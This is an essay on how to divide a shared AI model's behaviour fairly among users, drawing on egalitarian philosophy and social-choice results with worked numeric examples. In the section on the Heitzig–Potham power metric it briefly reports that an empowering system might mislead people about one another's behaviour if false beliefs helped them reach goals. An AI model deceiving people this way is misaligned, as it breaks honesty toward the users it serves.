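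In the running example, this insurance still requires a choice of p. Suppose two people agree on a division before learning who will have a conversion rate of 1 and who will have 0.25. If each maximizes the expected value of u^p / p, they choose the same split as the power mean with that p. At p = 0 they agree on equal shares, so they buy no insurance. At lower p they promise more than half of the behaviour to whoever has the low rate, and at higher p less than half. The economist John Roemer objected to Dworkin on similar grounds. Money is often more useful to a healthy person, so a sensible buyer might choose a policy that pays less in case of disability, but taking money from disabled people for that reason would seem unfair.

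The developer also has to know the true conversion rates to calculate the payouts. Bob's rate doesn't matter without insurance, but with insurance he can once again gain by lying about his rate.

### What there is to divide in a shared model

Dworkin's auction divides goods that people can own separately. Users of one chatbot share a policy, so it isn't obvious what an equal share of it would be.

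One candidate is equal influence over training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that the case for it depends on what annotators are for. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, for example about possible harms, a wide range of annotators matters more than proportional numbers. The case for equal influence is stronger if annotators have authority of their own, as a randomly chosen "mini-legislature" for the whole community. But equal votes don't guarantee anyone a result, as when Eve has one vote in 100 and loses every time.

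A developer could also give everyone the same labelling or computing budget, which is easy to verify and doesn't grow when someone complains. An equal labelling budget affects how accurately the developer measures each person's rewards, but doesn't determine how to combine them. It also doesn't ensure equal accuracy, because someone whose label noise has four times the standard deviation needs about 16 times as many labels for an equally accurate estimate.

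The closest counterpart to Dworkin's equal purchasing power is an equal share of the probability over outcomes, so that each of n people controls 1/n of what the model does. Random dictatorship achieves this. Alternatively, each person could propose a complete division of the model's behaviour, and the developer could average the proposals. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of combining people's proposals for dividing time or money, and found that the plain average did best on fairness.

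People can still move an average towards what they want by exaggerating. Suppose Ann wants 60% of answers to be detailed and four other people each want 40%. The average is 44%, but if Ann claims to want 100%, it rises to 52%, which is closer to the 60% she wants. However, she can't move the average by more than 20 percentage points, whatever she reports.

### Sen's objection

An equal split gives Ann a reward of 0.50 and Bob 0.125. This may be fair if Bob is merely hard to impress, but it looks much worse if he is blind and his screen reader can't handle the model's tables.

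The economist Amartya Sen has made this objection since 1980. Two people with equal money are not equally free to live as they choose if one must spend most of it coping with a disability. Sen therefore looks at capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be, such as moving around or taking part in public life. On this view, caring about resources in themselves is a kind of fetishism, since they matter only for what people can do with them.

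For a chatbot, the relevant capabilities might include understanding a letter from a hospital or completing a job application with the model's help. A developer can test these by watching whether people succeed. Dan has no claim to more if he completes every task, even if he dislikes every answer, but the blind user who fails because of the tables does have a claim. These tests still have measurement error, but they don't make a consistently harsh rater look deprived. To fake a low capability, people have to fail at the task, which hurts them when they need the result but matters little to them in a test session.

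The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three main criticisms of the capability approach. A person may never use the freedom that others paid for. Someone may squander whatever they receive and fall below the minimum again, so a promise to restore their capabilities has no natural limit. Somebody also has to decide which capabilities matter, though people disagree deeply about what makes a life good. Defenders of welfare add that Sen's charge of fetishism applies to capabilities too, because people ultimately want a good life, not a long list of options.

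### Power without knowing anyone's goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to avoid choosing a list. They propose that an AI system should increase people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without forming any belief about which goals those people have.

Their metric starts with V, the probability that person h would reach a goal g if they tried. This estimate allows for the person's mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. The system then adds up these probabilities across all the goals the person might have:

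X_h = Σ V_h(g)^ζ, and power W_h = log₂ X_h.

With ζ above 1, the metric gives more weight to reliable options. At ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham use in their experiment, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can reach each outcome with probability 1/2, and so has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or no power. Because every V lies between 0 and 1, nobody can become a utility monster by caring enormously about one goal.

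To combine people, the system maximizes

−(Σ X_h^−ξ)^η.

At any one moment, this objective ranks outcomes in the same order as a power mean of X_h with p = −ξ. The exponent η, which is above 1, affects only trade-offs over time. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, which gives a power mean of people's options, rather than their satisfaction, with p = −1.

They chose this value to protect a person's last choice. Reducing someone from two sure options to one raises their term, 1/X, from 0.5 to 1. Giving more options to one other person who has two can't make up for this, because it lowers that person's term by less than 0.5. But two people can make up for it if each goes from two options to more than four. Among a million people with two options each, an average gain of about two millionths of an option would be enough. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving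 AI*, gives the general condition that no gain to k such people can compensate for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a million others therefore takes a ξ of about 20, or p = −20.

The successor paper links the metric explicitly to Sen and derives it from axioms. One axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave the total unchanged. Together with the other axioms, it forces p to be below 0.

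The 2025 paper tested the idea in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing the goal. The experiment shows that a robot can learn to help someone without knowing their goals, but it couldn't test the aggregation formula because there was only one person in the grid. The 2026 paper adds no experiments.

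### Hard to empower instead of hard to satisfy

This metric gives nobody priority for being dissatisfied. If Dan can do as much with the model as anyone else, he counts as equally powerful. But some people are hard to empower. Suppose each person's X equals their share of the behaviour times a conversion rate. Someone with Carol's rate would then get the same outsized share of the behaviour as she did at p = −1. The case for helping this person is stronger than it was for Carol, because they really can do less, but the others still give up just as much of the behaviour.

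Errors and lies can also enter through the system's estimates of power, which rely on a model of how well each person pursues their goals. The system therefore gives priority to anyone whose competence it underestimates. Bob could exploit this by making deliberate mistakes. If he has two options he can achieve with certainty but appears to miss his target 10% of the time, his X falls from 2 to 1.62, and a small increase in X counts 1.5 times as much.

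The metric also doesn't account for what people care about. Being able to decorate a room in ten ways counts as much as being able to decorate it in nine ways and cure an illness. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, but it would then have to learn preferences again. They also acknowledge that the system might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach more goals.

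Related experiments show why it matters whose influence the objective includes. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's actions influenced their later situation in grid worlds with movable boxes. In 27–56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, an assistant that maximized one user's influence left a bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did. For an assistant that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49–96%, and the highest figure came when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place.

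In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the sum of both people's influence. This raised the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, but left the user significantly worse off. A plain sum is the p = 1 case, so the follow-up didn't test the inequality-averse version either.

Scale is another obstacle, since most work on such measures uses very small environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in larger ones, including the game Crafter, where an agent built a house as a result of maximizing its own power. The paper does not measure the power of the people an agent serves.

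### Envy-freeness

Dworkin's auction satisfies a test that a developer can also use without an auction. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) writes this as

u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j) for every pair of people i and j,

where A_i is what person i receives. Both sides use the same person's utility function. Multiplying all of Bob's rewards by 10 or adding 5 to them therefore can't change the result, and nobody has to compare his satisfaction with Ann's.

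When everyone uses the same model, however, A_i and A_j are the same. A model that always writes to Ann's taste passes the test, because Bob would gain nothing by swapping his copy for hers. Envy-freeness rules something out only when the developer treats users differently, for example by personalizing answers or rationing computing time.

*Envy-Free Classification* (2018) applies envy-freeness to machine learning systems that assign each person a probability distribution over outcomes. Envy-freeness here requires that nobody prefer someone else's distribution to their own. The paper also defines an approximate version, in which at most a fraction α of pairs of people involve envy greater than β.

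Later work examines the trade-offs of removing envy. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (2025) studies a system that serves users one after another. Coordinating their arrival order can greatly reduce envy without changing how the system makes decisions. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) studies services that recommend people from two groups to each other. An envy-free policy always exists in this setting, but it may produce fewer successful matches, and the policy with the highest total welfare may not be envy-free.

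Suppose a developer divides computing time among 100 users. An equal split is envy-free whatever the users' conversion rates, so Carol gets no extra time for being hard to satisfy. If she received half the time, as she would under max-min, the other 99 would envy her.

Errors in measuring users' rewards are more of a problem with personalized policies. Suppose Bob likes the policies of all 100 users, including his own, equally well, and the developer's estimates of his rewards for them have independent errors. There is a 99% chance that somebody else's policy appears better for him than his own. A tolerance such as β prevents most of these false alarms, but it also hides small amounts of real envy.

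Strategic users can pretend to envy others. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) shows that this is hard to prevent even when only two people share one divisible good. Each person has a balanced cut, a point that divides the good into two parts they value equally. If people's balanced cuts can lie at three or more different points, no rule is at once strategyproof, envy-free and efficient, where efficient means that nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off.

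The test also doesn't measure how well anyone is doing. If two people want one indivisible item, the only envy-free solution is to give it to neither. Sen's objection applies here too, because Bob, who uses a screen reader, has as much computing time as Ann and so doesn't envy hers, although she can do far more with it.

### Fair shares of outcomes that everyone shares

For a model that everyone shares, the natural counterpart is a guaranteed chance of getting an outcome one likes. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies groups that divide time or probability between shared outcomes. Each person either likes or dislikes each outcome, and their satisfaction is the total probability of the ones they like. Individual fair share requires each of n people to have a satisfaction of at least 1/n, as if everyone owned an equal part of the decision.

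*Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003) first studied this guarantee. It proved that, with enough people and outcomes, no rule that treats people and outcomes symmetrically can combine the guarantee with efficiency and strategyproofness. Slides on a later result, *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023), show that the impossibility still holds if the rule only has to give everyone more than zero. Five people and four outcomes are enough for the proof.

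Suppose the outcomes are four answer styles, A to D, and the five users like these:

| User | Styles the user likes |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | A and C |
| 3 | A and D |
| 4 | B and C |
| 5 | A and B |

Swapping the names of B and C only makes users 2 and 5 trade places, so a symmetric rule must give B and C the same probability. That probability can't be zero, because user 4 likes only B and C. User 5 dislikes C, so they are satisfied less than 100% of the time.

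Now suppose user 5 claims to like B and D instead. This makes C and D interchangeable, so they must have equal probabilities. If these were above zero, the rule could move C's probability to A and D's to B. User 1 would gain, and nobody else would lose according to their reports. Efficiency therefore rules out C and D, which leaves only A and B. User 5 really likes both, so the lie raises their satisfaction to 100%.

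Familiar rules each fail to meet a different requirement. The conditional utilitarian rule in the table gives every user a fifth of the probability and assigns that share to the most popular style the user likes, dividing it equally among tied styles.

| Rule | User 4, honest reports | User 5, honest | User 5, lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
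| Nash welfare | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Leximin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The utilitarian rule is efficient and strategyproof but ignores user 4. The conditional utilitarian rule protects user 4 and is strategyproof, but it can be inefficient. If user 5 really did like B and D, this rule would satisfy user 1 only 60% of the time, when 70% was possible without satisfying anyone else less often. Nash welfare and leximin are efficient and give everyone a fair share, but the user who lies benefits under both.

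A person can gain far more by lying under leximin than under Nash welfare. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove that lying can at most double a person's satisfaction under Nash welfare, while under leximin the largest possible factor grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. They also show that no rule that maximizes a sum of strictly concave functions of people's satisfaction has a limit below two. These rules include every power mean with a finite p below 1. In their simulations, someone could gain by lying under both rules in almost every case, but the gains under Nash welfare were never large.

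The treatment of groups is another reason to prefer p = 0, which is Nash welfare, among power means. Leximin treats 99 people who agree as one person, so Eve gets half of the probability when she disagrees with them, while Nash welfare gives her 1%. Brandl and colleagues report that among rules that maximize a sum Σ g(u_i), only the logarithm, which gives Nash welfare, guarantees every group influence in proportion to its size, and only the plain sum is strategyproof. Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, found that a similar group guarantee is compatible with efficiency and strategyproofness only if there are at most four people or three outcomes.

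Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that people never gain by lying under leximin if the developer denies them the outcomes they claim to dislike, though even then they can gain by lying under Nash welfare. For example, if user 5 falsely claimed to dislike style A and the model then refused to use it for them, the lie would leave them satisfied 50% of the time, down from 75%. A chatbot developer could enforce this restriction for writing styles or optional features, but not for a trait such as accuracy that affects every answer.

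Fair shares handle hard-to-satisfy people well. Carol gets the same guarantee as everyone else, and the rules leave out anyone who, like Dan, dislikes every outcome. Measurement errors do limited damage under random dictatorship, because a mistake about one person affects only the 1/n of the behaviour that person controls. They matter more when a developer has to turn ratings into likes and dislikes, because someone who rates everything harshly may appear to like nothing and lose their share.

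The drawback is that a like counts the same whether a drug dose or a friendlier tone is at stake. Among a million users with nothing in common, each is guaranteed a one-in-a-million chance of an answer they like.

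## Holding people responsible for being hard to satisfy

A developer who stops measuring satisfaction will overlook people who are miserable through no fault of their own. The alternative is to keep measuring satisfaction but discount any part of a low reward for which the stakeholder is responsible. This idea comes from a philosophical debate about people with expensive tastes, who need unusually large resources to reach an ordinary level of welfare.

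### Dworkin's objection to equal welfare

*On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) retells Ronald Dworkin's best-known example, in which a man called Louis has trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as well off as other people. Equalizing welfare would make everyone else pay for them. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, explains that an egalitarian needn't condemn Louis for his taste but needn't finance it either. Dworkin's auction of resources would give Louis nothing extra.

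High standards can also lower someone's ratings without making their daily life worse. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, similar health and roughly the same day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is valuable. Jill has read Nietzsche and thinks most such lives are failures, so she rates her own life low. Dworkin sees no reason to move resources from Jack to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable.

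Asking people to compare their lives with the best they can imagine doesn't help. If Jack dreams of discovering how the universe began and Jill has no such dream, his present life looks like a small fraction of his ideal. Rescaling rewards by each stakeholder's best outcome has the same weakness if the developer bases that outcome on people's hopes instead of on what a policy could deliver.

Equal welfare does not encourage people to acquire expensive tastes. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow, 2006) points out that full compensation only makes people indifferent to acquiring them, and anything less gives people a reason to prefer tastes that are easier to satisfy. Suppose one of 100 stakeholders who all want different things trains herself to notice every flaw, and her conversion rate falls from 1 to 0.25. Max-min then gives her 3.9% of the behaviour instead of 1%, but her reward still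 falls slightly, from 0.0100 to 0.0097. Nobody gains under max-min by really acquiring a low conversion rate, although Bob gained by faking one.

### Equal opportunity for welfare

In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson agrees that equal welfare is a poor ideal. Two people with the same resources can end up with unequal welfare through their own choices, for example if they gamble and one loses everything, or if one neglects her own interests to save whales. He concludes that people should have equal opportunities for welfare, where welfare means the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences they would have after careful, well-informed thought.

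Arneson defines equal opportunity by picturing each person's possible lives as a decision tree that starts at adulthood. Opportunities are equal if everyone's best paths have the same expected welfare as each other, their second-best paths also match each other, and so on. He argues that people who find it harder than others to recognise a good path or stick to it should get extra help, unless they are responsible for that difficulty. In a 1995 postscript, he gives the example of guardrails at cliff edges, which protect only inattentive visitors.

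The claim that people are responsible for their preferences could mean that everything that shaped those preferences was within their control. Arneson thinks this is always false. It could also mean that people can now change their preferences, with some difficulty and with foreseeable results. This is sometimes true, but it doesn't rule out compensation. Someone who is hard to satisfy could still deserve just enough help to be able to reach other people's level of satisfaction by adapting.

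An essay in Boston Review illustrates the difference between opportunities and outcomes with a parent dividing an estate. One child wants to climb Everest, another needs an eighteenth-century violin, and a third has cheaper ambitions. To give them equal outcomes, the parent would have to leave most of the money to the first two. Equal shares might be enough for equal opportunity, if the children had equal chances while forming their plans.

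### Equal access to advantage

Cohen calls people who get little welfare from resources "bad converters", a term very close in meaning to people with a low conversion rate. Some of them are careless, like a shopper who buys food at an expensive store because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. Others need kidney dialysis. Many people, such as the habitually grumpy, fall between these extremes and are hard to classify. Cohen would compensate people for disadvantages they could not have avoided, and would help pay to overcome a disadvantage if that costs no more than compensating for it.

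Cohen and Dworkin both refuse to subsidise Louis, but for different reasons. Dworkin refuses to finance expensive tastes, while Cohen refuses only those that people choose to develop. They disagree about Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and can't help hating fishing, which is cheap. Dworkin would give Paul nothing, since he could afford to fish as easily as anyone else, but Cohen would subsidise his photography.

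Cohen also thinks welfare is too narrow a measure. He imagines a man whose legs are paralysed and who can move his arms easily but suffers severe pain afterwards. The man should get a wheelchair even if he is cheerful, and painkillers even though he can move his arms. Cohen therefore proposes equal access to "advantage", which includes both resources and welfare. He admits he has no systematic way to combine the two, so a developer would still have to decide how a wheelchair compares with pain relief.

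### Whether responsibility collapses back into equal welfare

Dworkin later replied that this alternative is equality of welfare under another name. As Knight (2009) summarises his argument in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, people cultivate a taste because of deeper tastes they did not cultivate. Louis presumably took up claret because he already wanted a refined life, and he never chose to want that. If no taste is ultimately chosen, a principle that compensates for unchosen tastes must compensate for all of them.

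Arneson accepts part of this. If hard determinism is true, meaning that causes outside our control fix everything we do and nobody is responsible for anything, the two principles give the same results. According to Knight, Cohen replies that they would still differ in principle, because equal welfare would compensate Louis whether or not he chose his taste, while equal opportunity would compensate him only because he had not chosen it.

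Cohen also denies that we need a sharp line between choice and luck. He thinks choices are more or less genuine, depending for example on how much the chooser knew, and that compensation can vary accordingly. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of total collapse, since few people believe that Louis and a person born with a disability are equally responsible for their situations. But a developer would still need a number for how responsible each stakeholder is, and the theory doesn't provide one.

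### Two stakeholders with the same low reward

To turn the idea into an objective, suppose that six people want different things and divide one unit of behaviour. Three write in a language the model handles well, and the other three write in one it handles badly, which halves their conversion rates. Each group has an easygoing member, one with ordinary standards and an exacting one. Grace is the exacting member of the first group and has cultivated her standards, while Farid is the member of the second group with ordinary standards. Both have a conversion rate of 0.25, so with equal shares of one sixth, each would report a reward of 0.042.

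Plain max-min treats Grace and Farid alike. A responsibility-filtered version scores everyone as if they had ordinary standards, so Grace's rate becomes 0.5 and Farid's stays at 0.25. It then maximizes the lowest adjusted reward.

| Language | Standards | Conversion rate | Share, plain max-min | Share, filtered | Actual reward, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handled well | Easygoing | 1 | 5% | 11% | 0.111 |
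| Handled well | Ordinary | 0.5 | 10% | 11% | 0.056 |
| Handled well | Exacting (Grace) | 0.25 | 19% | 11% | 0.028 |
| Handled badly | Easygoing | 0.5 | 10% | 22% | 0.111 |
| Handled badly | Ordinary (Farid) | 0.25 | 19% | 22% | 0.056 |
| Handled badly | Exacting | 0.125 | 38% | 22% | 0.028 |

Plain max-min gives everyone a reward of 0.048. The filter moves behaviour from exacting people to easygoing ones, and the total reward rises from 0.29 to 0.39. Farid gains only a little, because plain max-min already compensated him for his language. If the developer held Grace responsible for only half of her shortfall, her rate would count as 0.375 and her share would be 14%.

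Improving the model in Farid's language would be better still. If his group's conversion rates doubled, everyone would get an equal share and his reward would rise to 0.083. Improving the model follows Cohen's advice to overcome a disadvantage when that takes fewer resources than compensating for it.

### Roemer's types and percentiles

The filter above requires the developer to know how exacting everyone is. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), the economist John Roemer proposed a way to avoid measuring this directly. A society first lists the circumstances for which people aren't responsible and groups people who share them into "types". Within each type, it ranks people by effort, or by their outcomes if more effort always leads to a better outcome. It then compares people at the same percentile of different types.

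Roemer uses percentiles because circumstances also affect how much effort people make. In his example, steelworkers typically smoke for many more years than professors. A steelworker and a professor count as having acted equally responsibly if each has smoked for the median number of years in their occupation. Comparing their years of smoking directly would mean blaming the steelworker for his surroundings.

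This resembles Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that principle as giving people with the same native talent and ambition the same chances of success, whatever their family background. Roemer's method can also treat native talent as a circumstance.

In the example, language defines the types, and being easy to please counts as effort. Farid ranks in the middle of his group, so the method compares him with the ordinary speaker of the other language. He has a claim to more because that speaker's conversion rate is twice his. Grace ranks last in her group, so the method compares her with the exacting speaker of Farid's language. She has no claim to more because that speaker is worse off than she is.

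Roemer's objective takes the lowest reward among the types at each percentile, then averages these minimums across all percentiles. Averaging is the p = 1 case, but a developer could combine the percentiles with a different p:

| How the objective combines percentiles | Grace's share | Farid's share |
|---|---|---|
| Average (Roemer) | 0% | 0% |
| Nash welfare | 11% | 22% |
| Max-min | 19% | 19% |

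With Roemer's average, the two easygoing people get everything. Nash welfare gives the same result as the filter, and max-min across percentiles reduces to plain max-min. Sorting people into types therefore still requires choosing p, but it allows one p for inequalities due to circumstances and another for those that remain.

Any circumstance missing from the list counts as effort. If blindness isn't on it, a blind user whose screen reader can't handle the model's tables will rank low within his type and lose his claim to help. A careless labeler would also seem hard to satisfy, so a developer would need to correct measurement errors before holding anyone responsible for the dissatisfaction that remained.

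### Compensation and reward

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet separate two requirements that the filter combines. Under the compensation principle, people who are alike in everything they are responsible for should end up equally well off, whatever their circumstances. In the example, this requires equal rewards for Farid and the ordinary speaker of the other language. Under the reward principle, people with the same circumstances should get the same resources, whatever they have chosen. This requires Grace to get the same share as the easygoing and ordinary people in her own group.

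The filtered division satisfies both principles only because a badly handled language halves everyone's conversion rate. Suppose poor grammar bothers exacting people more, so that the exacting speaker of Farid's language has a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.125. Compensation now requires that speaker's share to be five times Grace's, but Farid's to be only twice his counterpart's. Reward requires everyone who uses the same language to get the same share, so no division can satisfy both principles.

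Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe two ways to compromise. Conditional equality uses a reference level of responsibility, such as ordinary standards, and equalizes the rewards people would have if everyone were at that level. Egalitarian equivalence instead uses reference circumstances, such as the well-handled language, and gives each person the reward they would get from a common share of behaviour under those circumstances.

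| | Conditional equality | Egalitarian equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Each speaker of the well-handled language | 11% | 8% |
| Farid, and the easygoing speaker of his language | 22% | 17% |
| Exacting speaker of Farid's language | 22% | 42% |
| Rewards of Grace and that speaker | 0.028 and 0.011 | 0.021 and 0.021 |

Conditional equality satisfies the reward principle but leaves the hard-to-satisfy speaker of Farid's language with well under half of Grace's reward. Egalitarian equivalence compensates that person fully but greatly reduces everyone else's reward. The choice between them depends on who should bear the loss when a bad circumstance and a demanding taste make each other worse.

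For AI training, these ideas are only a proposal. MaxMin-RLHF and APPA, for example, give priority to groups whose recorded rewards are low or lagging, whether or not those groups are responsible for their low rewards. The closest application may be in research on fair prediction. In 2019, Heidari and colleagues used Roemer's ideas to interpret existing measures of whether an algorithm treats groups fairly, and to propose new ones. Their work concerns decisions about people, such as predictions of who will succeed, and not how to combine the rewards of people who use a model.

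### Convictions and tastes that become expensive

Someone has to decide what counts as chosen, and religious belief is one of the hardest cases. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon objected that it would be odd to compensate people for the guilt their religion makes them feel, even though most people don't choose their religion. Cohen responded by revising his principle to cover only disadvantages that people didn't choose and would choose not to suffer. Believers who think they ought to feel guilty would not give up the guilt, so they have no claim to compensation. But a poor believer who can't afford a pilgrimage does have a claim, because the expense is not part of what makes the pilgrimage worthwhile.

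Arneson gives a similar example of two tribes, one that uses a drug made from peyote in its ceremonies and another that uses a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion. A group that wants medical answers to respect a religious rule is in much the same position. Its members value the rule but wish the model didn't handle it badly. A filter that treated their religion as an expensive taste would penalize them for the model's failure.

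In later work, Cohen extended this protection to any taste that rests on a judgment of value, even a taste the person deliberately cultivated. He thought it unreasonable to expect people to act against what they sincerely value. Knight objects that almost every deliberate choice rests on some such judgment. Even someone who tries a drink on a whim may believe in living spontaneously. If all these judgments excuse people from responsibility for their tastes, Cohen's view comes very close to equal welfare. Knight suggests asking instead how far a person's values reduce their responsibility, which could vary from case to case.

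Grace may be a professional editor who believes that careless writing does harm. If so, on Cohen's later view, her standards would no longer count against her, and the filter would have to give her as much as it gives Farid. Knight's approach allows a smaller adjustment but requires the developer to judge how hard it would be for her to relax her standards.

A person can also be responsible for a taste without being responsible for its cost. In an example from Knight, Steve gave up hamburgers for steak when each cost £2, and could not have known that steak would later cost £10. Cohen would compensate him. Similarly, some users may have built their work around a feature that an older model handled well. If a new version handles it badly, they aren't responsible for the loss just because they chose to rely on the feature.

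### Harsh and demeaning judgments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked this whole approach in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She argued that it is too harsh on people who make bad choices, since it seems to allow a society to abandon an uninsured driver who causes a crash and is badly hurt. She also argued that it demeans the people it helps, and imagined official letters telling people they will receive money because they are untalented or unattractive. Deciding who deserves help would also require intrusive judgments about how people have lived.

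Anderson would instead guarantee everyone the capabilities they need to live as an equal citizen, whatever choices they have made. A developer could similarly ensure that everyone gets accurate medical and legal information before applying a filter to the rest of the model's behaviour. Otherwise, a discount meant for Grace's taste in prose would also reduce her influence over answers about her health.

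Cohen anticipated the problem of intrusion and joked about a visit from a "Ministry of Equality" official. He replied that his principle specifies only what people should have equal access to, and that other values may limit how far anyone should pursue it. This allows for guarantees like Anderson's. For example, reserving half the behaviour for equal shares would give each of the six people at least 8%, even under Roemer's average.

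The objection that compensation is demeaning is weaker in Farid's case, because telling him that the model handles his language badly criticises the model rather than him. Telling someone that the developer has given them extra weight because they can't enjoy things would be much more insulting.

### People who have adapted to bad treatment

A responsibility filter applies only to people with low rewards, so it misses those who should be dissatisfied but aren't. Amartya Sen and the political theorist Jon Elster have argued that people often adjust their desires to what seems possible. Someone who has lived with deprivation for a long time may be content with very little.

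Suppose the speakers of Farid's language have only ever used poor models, and so rate each answer twice as highly as they would if they knew what a good one was like. Their recorded conversion rates then match the other group's. The filter detects no inequality between the types and gives everyone 17%, so Farid's share falls from 22%. Comparing percentiles doesn't help, because everyone in his group has adapted.

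Arneson's definition of welfare offers a partial answer because it counts what people would want if they were fully informed, which might be more than they want now. But it also takes into account how strongly their present preferences resist change. If someone is certain to go on preferring cheap wine to poetry, wine is the better gift. The same reasoning could count people as well served if they have adapted to their circumstances so thoroughly that their preferences can no longer change. Arneson concedes that the theory may need an account of healthy preference formation that does not rest on preferences.

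Cohen's broader measure works better here because it includes resources as well as welfare. Tiny Tim should get a wheelchair even though he is happy, and Farid's group should likewise get a better model if the current one makes more errors in their language. The developer can count those errors without asking whether anyone minds them.

### Presenting choices as circumstances

Filtering changes what people gain by lying. Under plain max-min, Grace would gain by giving lower ratings. With filtering, her share in the example depends on the conversion rate of someone with ordinary standards in her language group, so she gains nothing by giving lower ratings unless her group is so small that her ratings change the developer's estimate for the whole group.

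She can gain by disputing why her reward is low. If she persuades the developer that she has ordinary standards and that some circumstance halves her conversion rate, her share rises from 11% to 20%, while Farid's falls from 22% to 20%. She might claim to have a reading difficulty, or say that her employer requires flawless prose. People who really have these problems would then face more suspicion and demands for proof.

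If a developer took account only of circumstances that are easy to check, such as the language someone writes in, it would miss many serious disadvantages that are private or hard to prove. Arneson acknowledges that the agencies responsible for distribution would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts they need, and that people have good reasons not to let governments collect them. Those reasons also apply to an AI company that wants to know why a user is dissatisfied.

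A group can still gain if its members all understate their satisfaction. If everyone who uses the well-handled language halves their ratings, the two types look equally well served and each person gets 17%. Grace's group gains and Farid's loses, although nobody in Grace's group has lied about their circumstances.
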